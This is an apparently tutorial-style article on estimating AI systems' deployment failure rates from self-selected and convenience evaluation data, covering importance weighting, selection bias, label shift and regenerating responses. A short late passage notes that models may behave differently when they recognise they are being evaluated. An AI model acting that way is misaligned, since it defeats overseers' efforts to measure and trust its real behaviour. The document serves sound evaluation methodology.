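# Estimating deployment failure rates from self-selected and convenience evaluation data

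## What a deployment failure rate is, and why volunteered data misstates it

The deployment failure rate of an AI system is the share of cases in ordinary use in which the system's response counts as a failure. A developer may want to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and a regulator may want to know how often it helps with a request it should refuse. The direct way to find out is to grade a random sample of live traffic, but few people can do that because user conversations are private. AI companies usually cannot share them with outside researchers, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog.

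Evaluators therefore often work with volunteered data, such as chat logs from people who agreed to release them, prompts that users sent in, bug reports, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Such data is a convenience sample, meaning that it was easy to get and nobody knows how likely any given case was to be included. Where people chose to take part, the sample is also self-selected. The failure rate in such data can be well above or below the rate in deployment, even with perfect grading and a million cases. Reweighting the cases can sometimes correct the difference, but only under two assumptions about how the data came about, one of which cannot be confirmed from the data.

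### Defining the rate

A fixed grading rule gives each response a failure indicator L, which is 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it is not. The deployment population T is the distribution of cases that arise in use. The deployment failure rate is E_T[L], the average of L over T, which equals the probability that a case from T is a failure. The evaluation set is the collection of graded cases, and it comes from a source distribution S that nobody designed to be representative. The average of L over the evaluation set estimates E_S[L], which need not be close to E_T[L].

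NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", performance on one fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval because the questions in the set are a sample from that universe. For volunteered data, the universe of similar cases is S, so a valid interval for E_S[L] can still miss E_T[L].

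E_T[L] has a definite value only after the evaluator fixes the unit, the grading rule, the system and the period. Changing any of these can change the value substantially.

Take the unit, which may be a turn (one reply), a conversation or a user. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures describe what users wrote and are not failure rates, but the arithmetic is the same for failures. If 1.5% of replies fail, and failures strike independently, a user who sends 20 prompts has a 26% chance of meeting at least one. (Real failures probably cluster, which would lower that figure.)

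The choice of unit and grading rule can reverse a comparison between systems. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering four of the company's models, reports that 12.7% of o3's claims are incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's responses contain at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Neither measure is wrong, but a grading rule can give wrong results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the system card for that model, attributes one of its evaluation scores to requests to translate text with disallowed content, which do not break the company's policies.

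"System" has to mean everything that shapes the reply, including the developer's standing instructions, safety filters and tools as well as the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a model write the next reply, and graded the result. When they tested GPT-5.4 this way on its own traffic, differences between their setup and the live one were enough to shift the measured rates, and were the main cause of error in the categories with the largest forecasting errors. The period matters too. At the median across categories, misbehavior rates varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the standing instructions during the deployments complicate that comparison.

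T can be narrower than all use, even for evaluators with access that outsiders lack. Williams and colleagues had about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, but their "production" rates cover only users who allow their data to improve the models. They also exclude temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. They report these exclusions and grade only the final assistant turn with a fixed rule, so a reader can tell what the rate measures. An evaluator with worse data should be at least as specific about T.

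### Where volunteered data comes from

The best-known opted-in chat log is WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They offered the public free access to ChatGPT through a web application in return for consent to collect and release anonymized transcripts. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which analyzes WildChat, reports that the dataset holds 1,039,785 transcripts from April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024. A larger release runs to July 2025. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), which uses that release, notes that the public version contains only conversations not flagged as toxic.

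These transcripts went through several rounds of selection. Users had to want free access and be willing to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll raise the concern that people keep sensitive matters out of such a log. They also found that about 67% of their random subset had two user turns or fewer, and that 3% of the conversations consisted of a lone greeting. Analysts then filter the data further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* started from the 478,498 English transcripts, dropped immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. Those choices are sensible for studying how ordinary conversations go wrong. But a failure rate from that sample applies only to English, well-behaved, substantive exchanges, so a system that fails mostly on jailbreak attempts would look excellent on it.

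On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors see replies from two models and vote on which is better. Visitors may well come to test the models, using riddles and trick questions that few people ask in their ordinary work. Votes also don't show whether a reply failed, because the losing reply may be good and the winning one may be harmful. The evaluator therefore still has to grade the replies under a fixed rule.

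User-submitted test cases are even less representative of ordinary use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. These prompts are a reasonable test of progress on known problems but a badly skewed sample of use, since each was included because some answer to it had gone wrong. OpenAI gives the same warning about its hard test sets on mental health, whose error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Incident reports are the extreme case, because people file them when something fails. A file of 200 reports contains 200 failures and no count of the uneventful cases, so no weighting by topic or language can turn it into a failure rate.

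Volunteered ratings can misstate a failure rate in a subtler way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of interactions in which Anthropic's assistant Claude may disempower its users, sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. The share in the worrying categories rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But the paper notes that rated conversations follow a different distribution from general traffic, and that the mix may have drifted. As models improve, users may complain less about basic errors, and worrying conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated ones even if their frequency in general use had not changed.

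### What a different mix does to the rate

An average depends on what one averages over, as a small example in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows. A bridge has equal numbers of 2-meter and 8-meter spans, so the average span is 5 meters. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. The second average is the relevant one for a user's risk.

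Now take an invented AI assistant. Its developer holds 10,000 volunteered prompts, each with one graded response. Coding makes up 60% of them, everyday advice 35% and health 5%. In deployment the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. (How one gets hold of such shares is a problem in its own right.)

| Kind of prompt | Evaluation set | Share of evaluation set | Share of deployment | Failures | Failure rate | Weight | Weighted failures |
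|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 60% | 20% | 30 | 0.5% | 1/3 | 10 |
| Everyday advice | 3,500 | 35% | 60% | 35 | 1% | 12/7 | 60 |
| Health | 500 | 5% | 20% | 20 | 4% | 4 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 85 | 0.85% | | 150 |

The raw failure rate is 85 in 10,000, or 0.85%. The weight of each kind of prompt is its deployment share divided by its share of the evaluation set: 20/60 for coding, 60/35 for advice, and 20/5 for health. Each health failure counts as four failures and each coding failure as a third of one. The weighted failures total 150 in 10,000, or 1.5%, so the volunteered data understated the failure rate by almost half.

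Multiplying the difference in shares by the failure rate for each kind of prompt gives its contribution to the 0.65 percentage point shortfall. The surplus of coding prompts adds 0.40 × 0.5% = 0.20 points to the raw rate, and the shortage of advice prompts removes 0.25 × 1% = 0.25 points. The shortage of health prompts, the smallest category in the evaluation set, removes 0.15 × 4% = 0.60 points and accounts for most of the shortfall.

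The calculation also shows when there is nothing to correct. If all three kinds failed at the same rate, the mix would not matter. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the term "prediction error modifiers" for covariates that are associated with a given model's errors, and topic is one here. In general the error of the raw rate is

E_T[L] − E_S[L] = Cov_S(w, L),

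the covariance, within the source distribution, between a case's weight and its failure, provided the weighting is valid. If the kinds of case that volunteers under-supply fail more often, the raw rate is too low. If they fail less often, as when volunteers delight in trick questions, it is too high. Collecting more volunteers of the same sort helps with neither: 100,000 prompts in the same proportions would still give a raw rate of about 0.85%.

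### The weighting identity

The same correction works for any set of covariates X, meaning whatever is on record about a case before anyone knows the outcome: the prompt, its topic and language, the user group, the tools available. Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for the frequency of cases of kind x in the source and in deployment, and define the importance weight as w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). A weight above 1 marks a kind of case that is more common in deployment than in the evaluation set. The derivation takes two lines:

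E_T[L] = Σ p_T(x) · Pr_T(L=1 | x) = Σ p_T(x) · Pr_S(L=1 | x)

= Σ p_S(x) · w(x) · Pr_S(L=1 | x) = E_S[w(X)L].

The sums run over all kinds of case x and become integrals if X is continuous. We apply the result by averaging w(x)L over the evaluation set, which is the calculation that gave 150 in 10,000.

The first line replaces the chance of failure in deployment, Pr_T, with the chance of failure in the source, Pr_S. This step requires ignorability, which means that among cases with the same X, failures and non-failures are equally likely to enter the evaluation set. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives Zadrozny's 2004 statement of this condition. With s = 1 for a selected case and failure, L, in place of her outcome variable, it is P(s=1 | x, L) = P(s=1 | x). When ignorability holds but X is distributed differently in S and T, the chance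 of failure given X is still the same in both, and the difference between them is called covariate shift.

In the example, ignorability means that volunteered health prompts fail as often as health prompts in general. Suppose instead that volunteers share their questions about colds and vitamins but withhold those about overdoses and miscarriages. Then 4% is not the health failure rate in deployment, and the weight of 4 is applied to the wrong rate. The estimate would still be 1.5%, with the same apparent precision. Adding variables to X can help. If a system fails more in long conversations, for instance, X should include length, especially when two thirds of the conversations in the log are very short. But an evaluator can only condition on recorded variables, and no statistic computed from the graded volunteers shows how the ungraded cases would have turned out.

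The second line multiplies and divides by p_S(x), which must not be zero where p_T(x) is positive. This requirement, called overlap or positivity, means that every kind of case that occurs in deployment must have a positive chance of appearing in the evaluation set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, states the same requirement for training data. If the evaluation set in the example had no health prompts, the weight for health would be 20% divided by zero, and there would be no failure rate for a fifth of deployment. Volunteers can still supply kinds of prompts that never occur in deployment, because those prompts have a weight of zero and drop out of the estimate.

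Weighting by rarity comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) dealt with samples in which the designer knows each unit's probability of inclusion, and weighted each unit by the inverse of that probability. A person with a 1 in 50 chance of being picked counts for 50 people. Nobody knows the inclusion probabilities of a convenience sample, but the importance weight has the same form. If the evaluation set is a selected part of deployment traffic, Bayes' rule gives w(x) = P(s=1)/P(s=1 | x), where s=1 means the prompt was selected. This is an inverse inclusion probability times a constant. Under this assumption, the weights of 1/3 for coding and 4 for health mean that a coding prompt was twelve times as likely as a health prompt to be volunteered.

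### Measuring a system and training one

Shimodaira (2000) introduced the density ratio to the study of covariate shift as a way to fit models. He weighted each training example's contribution to the likelihood by p_T(x)/p_S(x). As *Stratified Learning* (2021) recounts, he showed that the fitted model then converges to the one with the lowest expected loss on the target distribution. Most later work on importance weights in machine learning is also about fitting models, so its advice can mislead an evaluator.

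In training, weights are sometimes unnecessary. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that this is true when the family of models under consideration is "well-specified", meaning that it contains the true relation between inputs and outputs. Under covariate shift that relation is the same in source and target, so ordinary unweighted fitting can find it from either, given enough data. Weights matter more when the family is too simple to contain the true relation, because they then affect which inputs the model fits best.

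No such exception applies to measurement, because the system is fixed and the evaluator wants an average over T. Kimura and Hino treat weighted training separately from importance-weighted cross-validation, a 2007 method that weights errors on held-out data to estimate a model's expected error on the target distribution. An evaluator's problem is of the second kind, but simpler, since there is no training step to repeat. Even with a flawless model of how failure depends on X, an evaluator would still need the deployment mix. Someone who knew the rates of 0.5%, 1% and 4% exactly would still have to know that health makes up 20% of use, not 5%, to get 1.5%.

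## How the evaluation data was selected, and when correction is possible

Weighting raised the hypothetical assistant's estimated failure rate from 0.85% to 1.5%, assuming that the assistant fails as often on volunteered health prompts as on other health prompts. An evaluator cannot check this assumption using the 10,000 graded responses. Any evidence about it must come from how the prompts reached the developer, so the evaluator should establish that before computing weights.

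### Writing down the selection mechanism

The selection mechanism is the process that determines which deployment cases enter the evaluation set. Documenting it means tracing cases from user input to grading and recording how many dropped out at each stage and what dropping out depended on.

Some people never had the chance to submit anything. WildChat, as Sheahan and Carroll describe, ran on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI models, so it could only attract people who visited that site. A feedback button in a phone app likewise misses everyone who uses the same model through their employer's software. The evaluator should list these groups, because weighting cannot correct for a group that is entirely absent from the data.

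People who could submit data also had to choose to, and it matters a great deal whether they chose before or after seeing the response. WildChat's users consented before the model had answered anything, so their decision could depend on what they planned to ask but not on whether the answer failed. Whether they stayed to ask a second question could still depend on the first answer, since a bad one may drive people away. Someone who presses a thumbs-down button has already read the answer, so the decision to press it can depend on whether the answer failed.

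Filtering comes last, and evaluators easily forget it because they often do it themselves. WildChat's toxicity filter, for example, removes some of the cases that an evaluator of toxic replies wants to count. Removing duplicates also changes the rate, because a question asked by a thousand users is counted only once.

Choosing what to grade is a filter too. Suppose a developer grades every health prompt in a log but only one coding prompt in ten. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this combination, in which the source differs from the target and an earlier decision also determines which outcomes anyone observes. Their main example is medicine, where a hospital may learn the diagnosis only of the patients it tests. If the decision depended only on recorded covariates, a second weight undoes it:

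E_T[L] = E_S[w(X) · (D/π(X)) · L],

where D is 1 for a graded case and 0 otherwise, and π(X) is the chance that a case of kind X gets a grade. Each graded coding prompt counts ten times, and the importance weight then applies as before.

Survey statisticians have long kept accounts of how their data was selected. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) gives one for the Household Pulse, a US Census Bureau survey about the pandemic. The Bureau had a phone number or email address for about 81% of the households on its master list. It sent the questionnaire to a random sample of those households and waited for replies. Only the sampling step was random. Bias at any step can substantially change the result, so random sampling does not make up for a skewed contact list or a low response rate.

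### Recorded covariates, unrecorded factors and the failure itself

For each stage, the evaluator then asks what inclusion depended on. The answer determines whether weighting can work.

| Inclusion depends on | Example | Does weighting on X recover the deployment rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded covariates only | An opt-in log with too many coding prompts | Yes, given overlap |
| Unrecorded factors related to failure | A log from which people withhold urgent health questions | No, unless someone records the factor |
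| The failure itself | Bug reports, thumbs-down ratings, filters on replies | No; it takes a known submission ratio or unlabeled deployment data |

When inclusion depends only on the recorded covariates X, ignorability holds and the weights of 1/3, 12/7 and 4 are correct. Statisticians then call the uncollected outcomes "missing at random", a confusing name because the gaps can be highly systematic as long as X accounts for them.

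Unrecorded factors bias the estimate only if they are related to failure among cases with the same X. Urgency is a plausible example. Suppose that 400 of the 500 volunteered health prompts are routine questions, of which 8 fail (2%), and 100 are urgent ones, of which 12 fail (12%). Together they give the 4% failure rate in the original table. If half of the health prompts in deployment are urgent, the true health failure rate is 7%, and the overall rate is 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 1% + 0.2 × 7% = 2.1%. An evaluator can get this figure by labeling each prompt as routine or urgent and learning the urgent share in deployment. With only the topic recorded, the evaluator would estimate 1.5%, and nothing in the data would show that this is too low. When nobody can record the factor, the evaluator can still put bounds on how far it could move the estimate.

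A source's row can depend on the grading rule. For example, removing toxic conversations is selection on the failure if L marks toxic replies, but it probably acts more like selection on topic if L marks arithmetic mistakes.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the error that selection causes. Take a deployment population of N cases, of which n enter the evaluation set, and let s be 1 for a case that enters and 0 for one that does not. Then

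(mean of L in the evaluation set) − (mean of L in the population) = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between s and L across the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of L.

To prove the formula, let E denote the average over all N cases. The evaluation-set mean is E[sL]/E[s], and subtracting E[L] leaves (E[sL] − E[s]E[L])/E[s], which is Cov(s, L)/E[s]. The covariance is ρ times the product of the standard deviations of s and L. Since s has mean f = n/N and standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), dividing by f gives the square root in the formula, √((1 − f)/f).

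This is algebra, and it holds however the data arose. But the evaluator doesn't know ρ. Every case in the evaluation set has s = 1, so the set contains no direct information on how inclusion varies with failure. Meng points out that this has to be so, because anyone who could estimate ρ from the sample could compute the error and subtract it.

Simple random sampling keeps ρ at about 1/√N, but when people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as N grows. The error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is √(N − 1) × ρ, so it grows with the population if ρ stays fixed. Meng used a survey on the 2016 US election to estimate ρ at about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered with that correlation, their average would have been about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 400.

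The error is larger relative to the failure rate when failures are rare. If ρ is 0.005, the evaluation includes 1% of cases, and the true failure rate is 0.5%, then σ is about 0.0705. The error is then 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.0705, or 0.35 percentage points, which is 70% of the true failure rate.

Bradley and colleagues were able to calculate ρ for three US surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a count of adults who had received a first dose. The errors below are for mid-May 2021.

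| Survey | Responses | Weighting variables | Error | Random sample with the same squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state and some other attributes | 17 points | about 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | Age, sex, education, race, state, household size | 14 points | about 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, education, race, region, income and others | 4.2 points | about 140 |

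The last column is 0.25 divided by the squared error, because 0.25 is the largest variance a yes-or-no answer can have. Its values agree with the calculation by Bradley and colleagues, who put Delphi-Facebook's equivalent sample size below 10 in April 2021. The two big surveys had narrow confidence intervals around the wrong number, while the Axios-Ipsos intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's count has errors too, so the analysis also allows for 5% and 10% misreporting.

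Some of the bias came from omitting covariates that the survey teams could have used. Delphi-Facebook did not weight on education, and even its weighted sample underrepresented adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 points. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey on education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence, among other things, contributed to the remaining bias. Neither of the big surveys asked about party, and the law bars Census agencies from doing so.

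Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave internet access to members who lacked it. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves using only age and gender, the estimate was about 2 points too high. Delphi-Facebook's estimate was 11 points too high in the same period. Small surveys were not always accurate, however, and two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they examined also missed the benchmark. The problem also appeared in Germany, where *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a median absolute error of 9.8 percentage points across 34 surveys on vaccination among people aged 18 to 59.

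Bias can distort trends as well as levels, as it did in the US surveys, where the errors grew from a few points in January to 17 and 14 points in May. This could have happened without any change in how people responded. As more people became able to choose vaccination, the same habits of responding could have become more strongly correlated with having had a dose. An evaluator who tracks a failure rate through volunteered ratings faces the same risk when a new model fails in new ways. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* adapts Meng's decomposition to a difference between two means, the quantity of interest when comparing two models.

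### When users submit failures

Suppose the assistant's developer adds a form on which users can submit any response, good or bad. Suppose also that the true failure rate on coding prompts is 0.5%, and that users submit 20% of the failures they see but only 1% of the successes. Out of 100,000 coding prompts, the assistant fails on 500 and succeeds on 99,500, so the developer receives 100 failures and 995 successes. The failure rate in the submitted set is therefore 100 out of 1,095, or 9.1%.

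In Meng's identity, this corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.13. The error is so large that an estimate from one randomly drawn coding prompt, which could only be 0% or 100%, would have a smaller expected squared error than the estimate from the 1,095 submissions.

Weighting on X does not remove the distortion, because the distortion is present within every kind of prompt. If the form covered all three topics, and the true failure rates were 0.5% for coding, 1% for advice and 4% for health, the rates among submissions would be 9.1%, 16.8% and 45.5%. Weighting these by the deployment shares of 20%, 60% and 20% gives 21.0%, compared with an unweighted rate of 23.3% and a true rate of 1.5%. Even with perfect knowledge of the deployment mix, weighting would remove only about a tenth of the error.

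#### Using a known submission ratio

If the evaluator knows how much more readily people submit failures than successes, the correction is simple. By Bayes' rule,

odds of failure among submissions = [P(s=1 | L=1) / P(s=1 | L=0)] × odds of failure in deployment.

For coding, the ratio is 20%/1% = 20. The observed odds of failure are 100/995, or about 0.1005. Dividing by 20 gives odds of 0.005025, which correspond to a failure rate of 0.5%. The correction depends only on the ratio, so users who submitted 2% of failures and 0.1% of successes would produce the same observed rate of 9.1% and need the same correction.

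The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the assumed ratio. If the true ratio is 20, assuming 10 gives an estimate of 1.0%, and assuming 40 gives 0.25%. A random audit of live traffic could measure the ratio, but it would also measure the failure rate directly, making the submissions unnecessary. The method is therefore useful mainly when an audit exists for another period or product and the evaluator has reason to think its ratio also applies to the current data.

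There are reasons to doubt that it would. People probably report obvious failures more readily than subtle ones, and they can't report a failure they don't notice. A user who follows wrong medical advice, for example, may consider the answer a success. If a new model makes fewer obvious errors and more subtle ones, the ratio falls even though users' reporting habits haven't changed. The ratio may also differ between topics, in which case the evaluator needs a separate one for each. And if people submit only failures, as with incident reports, the ratio is infinite and the method doesn't work.

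#### Using unlabeled deployment data

Unlabeled data from deployment can replace a known ratio. Suppose submission depends only on whether the response failed. Submitted failures are then a random subset of all failures, and likewise for successes. The distribution of X given L is therefore the same in S and T, and only the share of failures differs. This condition is called label shift, or prior probability shift.

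The developer builds a detector that flags prompts likely to lead to failure. Let a be the share of failures it flags, b the share of successes it flags, and m the share of all deployment prompts it flags. If r is the deployment failure rate, then m = ra + (1 − r)b, so

r = (m − b)/(a − b).

The evaluator measures a and b on the graded submissions and m on live traffic, which doesn't have to be graded. Suppose the detector flags 60% of submitted coding failures (a), 2% of submitted coding successes (b) and 2.29% of live coding prompts (m). The failure rate on live coding prompts is then (2.29 − 2)/(60 − 2) = 0.5%. A company can run the detector on its private logs and share only m with an outside evaluator.

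Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that this method converges to the right answer for any number of outcome classes. Their proof assumes label shift, source examples of every class that occurs in the target, and a detector whose confusion matrix (its table of predictions against true classes) is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if a and b differ. The detector can be biased or badly calibrated, because the formula uses its measured error rates. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a second family of methods, which estimates the class shares by maximum likelihood and treats the detector's output probabilities as if they were the true ones. These methods therefore depend more on those probabilities being accurate.

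Lipton and colleagues had medical diagnosis in mind. Diseases cause symptoms, so pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray during an outbreak, even though more people have it. Failures don't cause prompts, because prompts come first. Label shift holds in the submission example instead because submission depended on L alone.

For rare failures the method needs a lot of data. In the example, the estimate depends on the 0.29-point gap between 2.29% and 2%. The 2% figure comes from about 20 flags among 995 submitted successes, so its standard error is about 0.44 points. This gives the estimated failure rate an error of about 0.75 points, when the true rate is only 0.5%. Small violations of the assumption are as damaging. If the detector flagged 1.7% of successes in deployment instead of 2%, the estimated failure rate would be slightly below zero. A better detector helps, and it could also use the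 response or the user's next message. But annoyed users may both write angry follow-ups and submit reports, in which case submitted failures would no longer resemble other failures.

#### Choosing between the assumptions

Covariate shift and label shift can't both hold, except in trivial cases. Under covariate shift, the ratio of a case's frequency in T to its frequency in S depends only on x, and under label shift it depends only on L. If every kind of prompt sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds, a ratio that meets both conditions must be constant, so S and T are the same. The evaluator therefore has to choose between the two assumptions, mainly using the written account of the selection mechanism. For the submissions on all three topics, the estimated failure rate is 21.0% under covariate shift and 1.5% under label shift.

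Inclusion often depends on both the failure and some covariate. For example, coders might submit failures 20 times as readily as successes, and people with health questions only 5 times as readily. Chen, Zaharia and Zou call this sparse joint shift in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. The outcome and a few covariates change together, while the distribution of the remaining covariates, given those few and the outcome, stays the same. If the evaluator knows that topic is the only covariate involved, they can correct the estimate by applying the detector formula within each topic and weighting the results by each topic's share of deployment.

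If the evaluator does not know which covariates have shifted, Chen and colleagues' method searches for a small set that can explain the difference between the source data and the unlabeled target data. On real datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. Its answer is unique only if few covariates shift and the rest differ enough between outcome classes to tell the classes apart. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) gives a related result that generalizes the confusion-matrix method.

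Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues observe that if X has the same distribution in S and T, unlabeled data shows no change, yet the failure rate could have changed to any value. There is also no reliable way to find the right restriction from data. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), identifying covariates for which sparse joint shift holds is an open problem when theory does not supply them, and the two brute-force searches that Chen and colleagues suggested are questionable.

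### Why regenerating responses helps

If an evaluator can run the system, it is better to discard the collected responses and generate new ones, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. This is necessary if the log is old. For example, WildChat's original replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so grading them would measure those models.

Regeneration also deals with ignorability. Let x be the complete input, meaning everything the system receives before it replies, and let L* be the failure indicator for a fresh response. If the model and grader are fixed, and the grader sees only the input and the response, then

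P(L*=1 | x, s=1) = P(L*=1 | x).

Selection took place before the fresh response existed, so the old answer, the user's mood and the urgency of the question may have affected who submitted what, but they can affect L* only through x. The urgency of a health question, for example, can affect the model's response only if it shows in the wording, which is part of x. The chance of failure given x is also the same in deployment, provided the deployed system receives the same x and behaves the same way. Ulichney and Coston note that their versions of these two conditions can't be tested directly from data, but with regeneration the conditions follow from how the evaluator ran the experiment.

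Fresh responses do nothing about the mix of prompts, however. The prompts still come from S, and the evaluator still needs weights and overlap.

### Where regeneration falls short

#### Coarse summaries of the input

The argument assumes that x is the complete input. Nearly every conversation is unique, so evaluators can't weight on the complete input and in practice weight on a summary such as topic, language and length. Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that covariate shift is guaranteed to still hold for the summary, whatever the deployment mix, only if the summary is statistically sufficient. A sufficient summary keeps everything in the full input that bears on the chance of failure. In one of Tasche's examples, covariate shift holds for a single continuous covariate but no longer holds once that covariate is split into "high" and "low", wherever the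 split is made.

In the example with routine and urgent health questions, topic alone is not sufficient. Regenerating all 500 volunteered health responses would again give a failure rate of about 4%, but the deployment rate is 7%. Label shift is more robust to summarizing X, because if the distribution of X given L is stable, so is the distribution of any summary of X given L. This is why a detector that outputs only yes or no was good enough above.

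#### Prompts chosen for an earlier failure

Regenerating the responses removes the effect of chance in the original responses but not the effect of prompt difficulty, so how much it corrects the estimate depends on how failures arise. Suppose the developer uses the same model to regenerate every response in the 1,095 coding submissions from earlier. Each row below has a true failure rate of 0.5% and the same submission habits.

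| How coding failures arise | Rate in original responses | Rate in fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.5% of the time | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% of prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.5% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In the middle row, 105 of the 1,095 submissions are hard prompts, and about half of those fail again. If the evaluator could recognize the hard prompts and knew that they make up 1% of coding prompts in deployment, weighting would bring the estimate back to 0.5%. Knowing only that the prompts are about coding isn't enough to make this correction.

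Selecting prompts on which an earlier model failed also raises a later model's measured failure rate, but by a smaller and unknown amount, because the later model may fail on different prompts. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations consist of production prompts that previously induced misbehavior. To estimate a deployment rate from them, Williams and colleagues had to fit a line, on logarithmic scales, between earlier models' results on these prompts and those models' measured production rates. An evaluator without production rates cannot make this correction.

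#### Missing instructions, tools and history

Public logs rarely contain the complete input. They may lack the developer's standing instructions, files, search results and account settings that the live system would have had. A model tested on such logs may invent the contents of a file it would have read in deployment, or have no chance to delete the wrong file.

Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. Rebuilding the exact state of a company's servers may be infeasible, and letting an untested model act on the live ones could cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services, none of which an outsider with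 a chat log has. A judging model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these aids.

The input also includes the earlier conversation, half of which an older model wrote. In deployment, the new model would have written those earlier turns, and users would have reacted to them. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one turn. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but they caution that their results do not establish robustness to a step change in model capabilities.

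#### Harms that depend on who is asking

A grader who reads only the text may also be unable to apply the rule. Instructions for a high dose of a painkiller might be fine for a nurse but dangerous for a distressed teenager who types the same words. Here the system's reply depends only on x, but L also depends on the person. If distressed teenagers rarely volunteer their chats, the fresh responses are still independent of selection given x, but the failures are not. The evaluator can find out who the users are, or narrow the grading rule to what the text shows, which changes the quantity being estimated.

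#### Models that recognize a test

Finally, the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated. The chance of failure on a given prompt then differs between evaluation and deployment, even if every recorded word matches. Real conversations contain fewer of the usual cues than hand-written tests, and in measurements, models recognize them as tests less often, but Williams and colleagues warn that even subtle differences from the deployment environment can reveal a test. Weighting the prompts cannot correct for this, because it changes how much each prompt counts and not how the model responds.

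## Estimating the weights

Regenerating the responses doesn't change the skew in the prompts, so the evaluator still has to estimate the importance weights. For the hypothetical assistant, this took one division per topic because the topics and their deployment shares were given. In practice, the evaluator has to find those shares, and the prompts have no topic labels.

### What the evaluator knows about deployment

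The choice of method depends mostly on what the evaluator can learn about T. An evaluator who has individual deployment prompts, even ungraded ones, can compare them with the evaluation prompts and estimate a weight for any combination of covariates. Usually only the developer has these deployment prompts, but an outsider could send the evaluation prompts to the developer, who would estimate the weights and return one per prompt without sharing any private conversations. An outsider who has only summary figures, such as the share of conversations about work, can use raking, which adjusts the weights until the weighted evaluation set matches those figures.

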